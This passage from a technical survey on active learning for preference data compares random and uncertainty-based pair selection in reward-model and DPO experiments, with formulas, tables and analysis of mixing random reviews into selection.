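People rarely supply the labels in these experiments. An exception is *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), in which six people each compared 100 pairs of clips from a simulated maze. The researchers trained a reward model on 15 of each person's comparisons, chosen either at random or by one of four uncertainty measures. Random selection did slightly better than ensemble disagreement. When the researchers pooled all 600 comparisons, the two methods effectively tied, with the resulting policies scoring 122.5 for random selection and 122.6 for disagreement. Policies from the other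 three measures, two of which used information gain, scored between 103.6 and 106.9. On the much larger original dataset, disagreement consistently beat random selection. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of pairs to choose from, which makes picking informative ones matter more.

### Finding the best of a hundred responses

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported the first large gain for language models. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the labels, drawing each one at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. Two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time, which made them about as noisy as real ones. The reward model that guided selection was updated after each batch of 32 labels.

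They compared four ways of picking the two responses:

- Passive exploration takes two random responses and is the equivalent of random selection.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of ten heads.
- Double Thompson sampling takes the top-scoring responses of two randomly drawn heads, and draws the second head again if the two responses are the same.

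In the evaluation, each trained reward model chose the best of 100 new responses to a prompt. The simulator gave the probability that this choice would be preferred to an ordinary response from Gemini Nano, and the win rate was the average of that probability over 2,048 prompts and five random seeds.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that random pairs achieved with 30,000. Infomax, the purest uncertainty rule of the four, did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses labels on differences that don't affect the final choice. Suppose the reward model's estimates clearly place response A above both C and D, but leave the order of C and D uncertain. Infomax would select C and D for labeling, although A would remain the top choice whatever the label.

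This test was unusually hard for random selection. The win rate depends on recognising the best of 100 responses, but a random pair includes at least one of the top five only about 10% of the time, so most random labels concern responses that will never be chosen. Double Thompson sampling aims to select the best responses, which are the ones that affect the win rate.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked their uncertainty estimates. The ensemble predicted single labels about as well as an ordinary reward model but was much better at predicting two labels jointly, which matters more for selection.

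### No consistent gain in online DPO

Two years later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) found no such advantage when the labels trained a policy directly. In each round of online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge labels some of the pairs, and the policy learns from them before generating more. The baseline picked pairs at random. The active method first kept the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, estimated from M responses y₁ to y_M to a prompt x as

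entropy ≈ −(1/M) Σ log π(y_m | x)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a response. From those prompts, it took the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is a response's score under DPO.

This is a poor test of pure uncertainty selection. A large gap in implicit reward means the policy predicts a clear winner, so the second stage favours the pairs that uncertainty sampling would leave out. The entropy in the first stage doesn't measure uncertainty about preferences either. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems could answer it, even if the policy has learned what reviewers like in poems. The formula also adds up the surprise of every word without dividing by length, so it probably favours prompts that call for long answers.

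The experiments used four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and prompts that tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges. The main measure was how often a judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's, averaged over three random seeds.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of policy, prompts and judge. It was ahead in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, by 3.4 to 18.7 percentage points. These six results aren't independent, but they suggest that the active method did some harm there.

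A win rate can also rise while the policy gets worse. In one run, the responses of the small model Gemma-2B became shorter until all 16 in a sample were empty, and the judge still gave the policy a win rate above 70%. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks as well. On the harmlessness prompts with random selection, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, it gained 0.1 points under the first judge and lost 0.4 under the second.

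This protection is less certain than it appears from the averages. The standard deviations for random selection were 14 to 16 points over three seeds, so one or two collapsed runs account for most of the loss. Active selection also had collapses on the instruction-following prompts. Under one judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by nine points or more in six with random selection and three with active selection.

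Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random selection, about 20 times as long. The extra three minutes are hard to justify when another model supplies the labels within seconds, but they would matter less if people spent several minutes on each comparison.

### A reward model and a policy can need different pairs

Preference pairs that help train a reward model may do little to improve a policy. Melikidze and colleagues tested both uses on the same data. For each prompt, 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters wrote answers, a selection rule picked two of them, and one of the larger models judged the pair. A separate reward model trained on the pairs picked by InfoMax, the rule based purely on uncertainty, did about as well as one trained on randomly selected pairs. They also used DPO to train a policy on each rule's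 pairs and averaged its gains on four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness.

The table orders the rules by the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rule | Average score of preferred answer | Average gap | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
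| DTS (double Thompson sampling) | 4.9 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Random | 4.5 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |

The policy gained only about a third as much from InfoMax's pairs as from random pairs. InfoMax tended to select answers from small, older models, whose quality varied so much that the ensemble could not predict it. As a result, even the preferred answers in its pairs were mediocre. DeltaUCB and DRTS, which select for a large gap in quality, gave the policy well over twice the gain that random pairs did. Much of the difference comes from the general helpfulness benchmark, but random selection still falls between InfoMax and these two rules on the other three benchmarks.

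The way DPO learns explains most of this. One label changes the policy's weights in the direction

β(1 − p) × [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where ∇ log π is the change in weights that would make a response more likely, β is a constant, and p is the probability that the policy currently gives to the reviewer's choice. Before training, p is 0.5 for every pair. The factor β(1 − p) is therefore the same whether the preferred answer is much better or barely better. If it is barely better, the policy moves towards something hardly different in quality from what it moves away from. A good preferred answer isn't enough, as DTS shows. Its preferred answers had nearly the highest scores in the table, but the rejected ones were almost as good, and the policy gained little.

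A reward model can learn more from two mediocre answers, because it doesn't have to produce anything like them. If one is slightly more accurate and the reviewer prefers it, the reward model can learn to favor accuracy in much better answers too. But it needs training pairs that differ in many ways, which DeltaQwen doesn't provide. DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it needs no labels. It produced the best policy and the worst reward model in the table, possibly because the reward model learned mainly to tell the two Qwen models apart.

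In theory, the two uses should not differ this much, because DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, and both should learn the same preferences given enough data on every kind of response. The difference comes from short training on limited data and depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the policy tests with two alternatives to DPO, SimPO and IPO. With SimPO, random pairs gave a gain of 0.166, and the two large-gap rules gave 0.175 and 0.181. These leads over random are no larger than the variation between seeds. InfoMax gained only 0.013 with SimPO, and with IPO it reduced the average by 0.264, as accuracy in mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero. The evidence against training a policy on the most uncertain pairs is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring large gaps.

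The reward-model results also need some caution. InfoMax led random selection by about 0.02 to 0.03 on three sets of prompts but trailed it by 0.054 on the fourth, while DeltaUCB led on all four. However, Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 combinations of settings for each uncertainty-based rule and kept the one that scored best on the same benchmarks they reported, while random selection had no settings to tune. In a separate check with five random seeds, perhaps with different settings, the average reward-model gain was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, almost the same as the 0.278 reported for random selection. The policy gains from the two rules in that check were 0.101 and 0.114, more than twice the gain from random pairs.

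### The tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues make the strongest claim for selection by uncertainty. Their policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, generated 16 responses to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 heads predicted the preference for every pair, and the system selected the pair on which the predictions varied most. A simulator, which was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the labels. After every 64 labels, the system updated its own reward model and the policy. The same simulator then compared the policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts with those of the starting policy.

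With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. But the offline system differed in much more than how it chose pairs. It collected all its labels on responses from the starting policy, trained the reward model on them, and then trained the policy. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore partly reflects the benefit of labelling the policy's current outputs, which Christiano and colleagues had already found to be large. It also reflects an improved training rule that adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, online training eventually made the policy much worse.

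A fairer baseline is Asghari and colleagues' online system, which has the improved training rule and the frequent updates but sends the simulator a random pair from the 16 responses. They plot the win rates of both systems and highlight the large improvement from the one that selects by variance, but they don't report how many labels it saved over random pairs. Because the online system also did much better than offline training, the saving from selection alone must be less than tenfold. The two systems also used different reward heads, a small neural network for selection by variance and a weighted sum for random pairs, but this probably matters little because the other systems did no better with a neural network.

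They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, again relative to offline training. This projection extends two fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

An example from the paper suggests why selection could help here. A prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A policy that answers the same prompt 16 times often produces near-copies like the first pair. If 12 of the responses gave one answer and 4 gave another, a random pair would contain both answers only 40% of the time, and labels on the other pairs would provide little information about which answer is right.

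Their system also avoids the trouble that InfoMax caused for policies. To improve the reward model, reviewers label the pairs it is uncertain about, but most of the pairs that train the policy are not reviewed. The system builds these from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so the policy learns mostly from pairs with large predicted gaps.

### Grading mathematics step by step

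A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of comparing two complete responses. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used uncertainty to select which mathematics solutions to label. Their method, ActPRM, puts an ensemble of heads on a 7-billion-parameter language model and examines each solution up to the first step it predicts is wrong. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, labels the solution if, on any of those steps, the ensemble's average confidence is below 0.95 or the standard deviation of its predictions is above 0.005. Training uses only the labeled solutions.

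Duan and colleagues started with 100,000 solutions and tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first error in a solution. With half the labels, selection by uncertainty reached an F1 score of 0.673. This matched the model trained on all the labels and was 3.3% ahead of random selection with the same number of labels. Selection by uncertainty reached its final score of 0.680 with 62.5% of the labels.

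They used the scores partway through ordinary training as the random baseline, rather than training separate models on random samples. This is reasonable because the full dataset was in random order, but it may slightly understate how well random selection performs. The small adjustments at the end of training usually improve a model, and the halfway scores would miss that improvement if the learning rate was still high. They also searched 12 combinations of the two thresholds and highlighted one. Most of the others beat random selection too, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of thresholds.

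Using both the average confidence and the disagreement worked better than using either alone. With disagreement alone, adding heads to the ensemble improved results up to about 32 heads.

Several features of the task favour selection. A step in a calculation is usually right or wrong whatever the reviewer's taste, so the labels are more reliable than most preferences. The method leaves out only the third or so of solutions that are already easy for the model, rather than spending the whole budget on the few hardest. Scoring takes little extra computation, because the model has to process the solutions it trains on anyway, and only the discarded ones add to the total.

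In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues applied the method to more than a million solutions and kept about 60% of them. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, 0.7 points more than the earlier model UniversalPRM, at about a fifth of the labelling cost. Part of the saving probably comes from cheaper labels, since UniversalPRM's labels came from a majority vote over several prompts.

### Why the results differ

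The tests gave their selection rules very different material to work with, and they also measured different things.

| Test | Selected from | Labels from | Main measure | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | ten times as many clip pairs as needed | true reward | policy's true reward | mixed |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 responses from one fixed model | simulator | win rate of best of 100 | much better with double Thompson sampling |
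| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | prompts, then responses from the current policy | reward models and GPT-5 | policy's win rate and benchmark accuracy | no consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax | responses from 30 models | language model | reward-model and policy benchmarks | tied for the reward model, worse for the policy |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses from the current policy | simulator | policy's win rate | better, by an unstated amount |
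| Duan and colleagues | 100,000 mathematics solutions | language model | finding the first error | better |

Random pairs are more useful when the candidates are more varied. With 16 responses from one policy, many random pairs are nearly identical, so a rule that avoids such pairs has an easy advantage over random choice. With responses from 30 models of very different sizes, the two in a random pair differ by almost a point on the judge's five-point scale, and a reward model can learn a lot from them.

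Variety among answers also helps explain why pairs with a large reward gap improved DPO for Melikidze and colleagues but not in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. A single small policy produces fewer answers that are much better or worse than its others. Melikidze and colleagues also measured the gap with an ensemble built on a Skywork reward model already trained on millions of comparisons, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* used the policy's implicit rewards, which contain no information about preferences at the start of DPO.

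Better uncertainty estimates may partly explain why Asghari and colleagues succeeded. Gleave and Irving used the same variance rule without success, but their model was much smaller and their ensemble members were probably too alike. The two experiments also differed in their labels, candidates and measures, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the estimates alone. Good estimates aren't sufficient either, since InfoMax used an ensemble on a strong reward model and only matched random selection.

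Frequent updates account for much of the largest reported saving, but they don't explain why selection beats random pairs in one test and not in another. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also updated its policy throughout training and found no consistent gain. Updates also help random selection. If the policy starts to produce a new kind of response because the reward model overrates it, those responses will make up a growing share of random pairs, and reviewers will see them without any selection score. An uncertainty score may then add less.

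The ranking of selection rules can reverse depending on how the reward model is tested. Double Thompson sampling was the best rule when the reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses from one language model. Melikidze and colleagues found that the same rule did worse than random selection on *RewardBench 2*, which tests the reward model on many kinds of response. A developer who will use the reward model only to choose among a policy's outputs has reason to concentrate labels on the best outputs. A developer who will train a policy against the reward model also needs it to give bad responses low scores, since the policy may otherwise learn to produce them.

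None of the large gains on language models came from people labelling the selected pairs during training. The simulators' noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward models assumed. Real reviewers differ in taste, take longer over some pairs than others, and may make more mistakes on the pairs that a selection rule picks. The experiments by Melo and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun used human judgements and found gains, but the judgements came from existing datasets, so neither measured how long the selected comparisons would take a reviewer.

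## Mixing random selection into uncertainty-based selection

The simplest way to combine random and uncertainty-based selection is to reserve a fixed share of the review budget, such as 20%, for outputs drawn at random and choose the rest by uncertainty score. A developer should draw the random outputs first, because a sample drawn after the highest-scoring outputs are removed no longer represents the whole pool. The developer should also record which outputs were drawn at random.

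Power sampling draws every item at random, but with a probability that depends on its selection score s:

probability of item i = s_i^β / Σ s_j^β

The exponent β sets how much the scores matter. An item with score s₁ is (s₁/s₂)^β times as likely to be picked next as an item with score s₂. At β = 0 this ratio is always 1, so selection is random. As β grows, the ratio rises without limit whenever s₁ is larger than s₂, so the highest-scoring item left in the pool becomes almost certain to be picked next. A batch of k items then almost certainly consists of the k highest-scoring items, which is top-k selection. The table shows each item's chance of being picked first from a pool of three.

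| Score | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 62.5% | 79.4% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% | 31.3% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 6.3% | 0.8% | almost 0 |

A developer can also start at random and shift towards uncertainty later. The standard selection loop makes this shift abruptly, right after a random seed set. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (Kirsch and Gal, 2021) suggests adjusting the exponent gradually to help with a cold start, but does not test this. A complete shift to top-k selection would end the random reviews just as the policy may be starting to produce new kinds of response.

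Scoring only a random subset of the pool does not replace any of these methods. With 16 candidates per label, as in Gleave and Irving, an item from the lower-scoring half of the pool could be chosen only if all 16 came from that half, which happens about once in 65,000 draws.

### Power sampling against top-k

The ranking of items changes as labels arrive, so Kirsch and colleagues treat the current scores as only a rough guide. They add random noise to the logarithm of each score and select the k items with the highest results. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing from the formula above without replacement. They tested this method mainly with BALD scores and β = 1.

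| Data | Batch size | Runs | Result for power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with added near-copies | 10 | 5 | clearly better than top-k, better than BADGE, almost equal to BatchBALD |
| MIO-TCD vehicle images | 100 | 3 | almost equal to BADGE, slightly better than top-k, much better than random |
| Infant health programme, estimating its effect on each child | 10 | 400 | significantly better than top-k and random |
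| Synbols (generated images of characters) with a rare group | 100 | 3 | equal to BADGE, slightly better than top-k |

On the digits, BatchBALD used batches of 5, and BADGE used batches of 20, the size at which it performed best. Power sampling overtook BatchBALD when Kirsch and colleagues tuned β to 8. On another Synbols dataset, where shapes hid parts of some characters, top-k entropy kept choosing unreadable images. Power sampling fixed most of this problem but still did worse than BADGE.

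Three runs are too few to establish that two methods are equal, and the networks for the vehicle and Synbols images had no weight decay, so tuning might change the results. The infant-health result comes from far more runs. Because power sampling is as fast as top-k selection, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues ask when the compute-heavy batch methods are worth using, in the version of their paper published in 2023.

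A test on text gave a similar result. Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2024), in *Active Learning to Guide Labeling Efforts for Question Difficulty Estimation*, fine-tuned a small pretrained language model to predict whether exam questions came from middle school, high school or university. They started with 500 labels and added 100 at a time, up to 10,000, with five runs per method. Top-k selection by variance tied with random selection. Power sampling from the same variance scores reduced the typical error by about 0.01 on a scale where adjacent levels are one point apart.

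Top-k selection raised the share of university questions in the labelled set from 13% to 45% and cut the share of middle-school questions from 25% to 6%, and the model became worse at judging middle-school questions. With power sampling, 19% were university questions and 20% were middle-school questions. The model did about as well on university questions as it did with top-k selection, although it was trained on far fewer of them. The comparison with random selection is harder to interpret, because only the two variance-based methods used dropout when making predictions.

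The power rule only partly solves the problem of near-duplicates. In the earlier example of apology pairs and unrelated pairs, top-k selection gained 1 bit and the best batch gained 2.34 bits. Power sampling with β = 1 takes between six and seven of the ten apology pairs on average and gains about 1.65 bits. Random selection would gain about 1.95 bits from this pool because every pair in it is worth labelling, but it would do much worse in a pool full of uninformative pairs.

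### Keeping every item's chance above a floor

Power sampling can still leave some items with almost no chance of review. If an ensemble is confidently wrong about an item, the item's BALD score might be 0.001 in a pool where the average is 0.1. With β = 1, its chance of review is a hundredth of what it would be under random selection.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) gives a theoretical reason to keep a minimum chance of selecting each item. As each item arrives, the algorithm sets a probability p of selecting it for labeling, then makes a random draw with that probability. Each selected item is weighted by 1/p in training, which makes the weighted loss an unbiased estimate of the loss on all the items.

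Their guarantee applies when p never falls below a floor p_min. Suppose the learner chooses among a finite number |H| of models, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. After T items have arrived, the following holds for every model at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

|weighted loss − true loss| ≤ (√2 / p_min) × √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T]

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the learner eventually finds the best model in the set, even when labels are noisy and no model is perfect. This rules out the lasting error that Dasgupta and Hsu describe.

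The guarantee covers safety but does not ensure any saving in labels. In the worst case, the learner needs up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, which is 50 times as many with a floor of 0.2. The floor is also a share of all items, not of the budget. If a developer spends 200 random reviews on a pool of 100,000, each item's guaranteed chance of review is only 0.2%, and the formula gives no useful bound. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that the guarantee is also restricted to a finite set of models and to a learner that cannot look through a pool before choosing.

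Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a version that needs no fixed floor. It sets p to the largest difference in loss between any two still-plausible models, and its final loss is provably close to that of a learner that sees every label. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives new bounds for weighted schemes of this kind.

For their main practical test, Beygelzimer and colleagues trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and set p to 0.1 plus 0.9 times the trees' largest disagreement in loss. On five standard datasets, the method requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Compared with training on every label, its error rate was at most 0.8 points higher on four datasets and 3.1 points lower on the fifth, which had only 230 test items. These results do not show that the method beats random selection, because they compare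 it with labelling everything, and a random sample of the same size might have done just as well.

### What 200 random reviews can do

Suppose a developer has 1,000 reviews and reserves 20% of them for random items. Let u be an item's chance on each draw under random selection and v its chance under the selection rule. The weight that corrects for the mixture is

weight = u / (0.2u + 0.8v) ≤ u / 0.2u = 5

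The largest possible weight is 5, for an item that the rule would never choose, while an item that the rule favours tenfold gets a weight of about 0.12. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) gives the general formula for the maximum weight, which is 1 divided by the random share. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that a method that sets its own selection probabilities can correct its bias exactly.

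Even with limited weights, the 1,000 labels are not equally useful for measurement. If the 800 selected items come evenly from the most uncertain tenth of the pool, the weighted set is worth about 222 random labels for estimating an average over the pool, by the standard formula for effective sample size. The 200 random reviews provide nearly all of that precision.

Those 200 reviews are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If reviewers find errors in 10% of them, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 4 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%.

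Random reviews are much less useful for rare faults. If a fault affects 0.5% of outputs, the chance that none of 200 randomly chosen outputs shows it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 600 random reviews. Finding no example in 200 reviews shows only that the fault probably affects less than about 1.5% of outputs.

The next table shows the same calculations for other shares of the same budget. The last column gives the largest number of extra labels the random share could require if uncertainty-based selection works and the random labels contribute nothing.

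| Random share | Largest weight | Margin on a 10% error rate | Chance of missing a 0.5% fault | Most extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | ±8.3 points | 78% | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | ±5.9 points | 61% | 11% |
| 20% | 5 | ±4.2 points | 37% | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | ±2.6 points | 8% | 100% |

The margins of error and the chance of missing a fault depend on the number of random reviews, not on their share of the budget. A developer with a budget of 10,000 reviews could reserve only 5% for random selection, which would still be 500 reviews.

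### Failures that random reviews correct or only dilute

Random review can catch confident errors because it selects items regardless of the model's confidence. A random sample of 200 would contain about ten of the very short answers that the model in the earlier example wrongly rejected. Labels for the first few may also make the model less confident about the other short answers, and uncertainty-based selection can then send more of them to reviewers. A small share of random reviews can therefore have a large effect on this kind of error.

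Random picks also limit selection bias. They keep in the labelled set some of the ordinary items that a successor model may need, and they provide labelled items from every part of the pool for importance weighting.

Random reviews also provide an unbiased test set, which items selected by uncertainty cannot. A developer can use each new batch of random items to test the current model, then add the batch to the training data. The test result applies to the model as it was before training on that batch.

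Adding some random selection does little to reduce the number of reviews that go to unlearnable items, because the part of the budget assigned by uncertainty still goes to them. In the earlier pool, where a fifth of the comparisons were unlearnable, selecting purely by uncertainty could use all 1,000 reviews on them. Choosing 20% of the reviews at random would reduce that to about 840, while choosing all of them at random would reduce it to 200.

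The same is true of noisy labels. If reviewers mislabel 30% of the comparisons selected by uncertainty and 15% of random ones, a set that is one-fifth random has 27% wrong labels. Adding more random items reduces the damage only in proportion to their share of the set, so a developer who finds either problem should change the selection rule or filter the pool.

### The cost when selection works

Choosing a share of the samples at random can lose some of the benefit of active learning. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes a content-moderation system whose developers started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and used active learning to choose more from real traffic. About 40% of the chosen samples had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random samples. In every category, three rounds of active learning also improved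 the classifier more than random selection did.

At those rates, 1,000 selected reviews would find about 400 undesired samples. Replacing 200 of them with random reviews would reduce the total to about 327, and making up the difference would take about 220 more reviews.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier examples in which a model needs 50 comparisons that carry a particular lesson.

| Situation | Random only | Selected only | 20% random |
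|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, and the model is uncertain about them | 5,000 | 250 | 309 |
| Rare, but they look like everything else | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rare, and the model is confidently wrong | 5,000 | 25,000 | 13,900 |
| Common | 167 | 83 | 93 |

Choosing 20% of the outputs at random never requires more than 1.25 times as many labels as pure uncertainty-based selection, or more than five times as many as random selection. This makes it a good choice for a developer who does not know which row applies. The calculation assumes that the other labels do no harm and that selection does not improve as random labels correct the model, so it probably overstates the number of labels needed in the third row.

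Mixing in random selection can do more harm when the goal is measurement. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) notes that a mixture with a random component is never much less precise than random sampling, but it can be far less precise than the best selection rule alone. Mixing also doesn't reduce the computation needed to score the pool.

### A running test of selection

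Reserving a share of the labels for randomly chosen items lets a developer compare uncertainty-based selection with random choice throughout the project, without paying for a second full set of labels. With 200 random items, the developer trains two copies of the model from the same starting labels, adds 100 of the random labels to one and 100 selected labels to the other, and tests both on the remaining 100 random items. The developer then swaps the two halves of the random set and repeats the test, so that all 200 items are used for both training and testing.

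This test can detect a serious failure but not an ordinary gain. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the test items. With 200 items, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points, so the test reliably detects only differences of about 9 points or more. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 3,900 random items, and more once variation between training runs is included. A developer who sees no difference after 200 reviews has ruled out only a large loss or a large gain from selection.

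Confident errors are easier to detect. Suppose the model gives its preferred response a probability of at least 0.9 on 80 of the 200 random comparisons. If its probabilities are right, reviewers should disagree with it on at most about eight of these. If they disagree on 20, that is strong evidence of a problem, although a second reviewer should check whether the model or the first reviewer was wrong.

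Counting how many failures each method finds is also quick, but it can mislead, as it would have in Silcock and Löwe's hate-speech task.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a developer who has recorded the selection probabilities can also use labels collected under one rule to estimate how another rule would have performed, without new labels. The estimate will be poor if the second rule favours items that the first rarely chose.

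The results could also determine what share of outputs to choose at random. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) move between uniform and uncertainty-based sampling according to how good the uncertainty scores are. They warn that inaccurate scores can make estimates from uncertainty-based sampling less precise than those from uniform sampling, and their method guarantees an estimate at least as good as the uniform one. The method suits a developer who wants to estimate a policy's error rate. The guarantee does not cover training a reward model, where the aim is to improve predictions rather than measure a single quantity.

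### Mixed selection on preference data

Recent experiments on preference data have focused more on pure selection rules than on hybrids. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random selection with one active method, and lists hybrid scores and schedules that change during training as future work. *CoAct* (2026) compares its own method with random selection, entropy, the smallest gap in predicted reward, and a two-stage combination of two uncertainty scores, entropy and reward gap. None of these four baselines combines uncertainty-based selection with a reserved share of random items.

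The case for adding random selection when choosing preference data therefore rests mainly on the calculations above and on results from other tasks. Any loss from adding it would depend on the selection rule. Choosing some of the data at random would probably have lost part of the gain that Zhao and Jun found on recorded human preferences. Little would have been lost with InfoMax, which only tied with random selection for training a reward model.

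When selection only decides which two responses to compare for each prompt, every prompt gets a review anyway. The developer could choose the pair at random for one prompt in five. Those pairs would show how well the reward model works on the policy's ordinary outputs. Drawing random pairs in every round matters more here than with a fixed pool, because a random sample from the start of training contains none of the responses that the policy learns to produce later.
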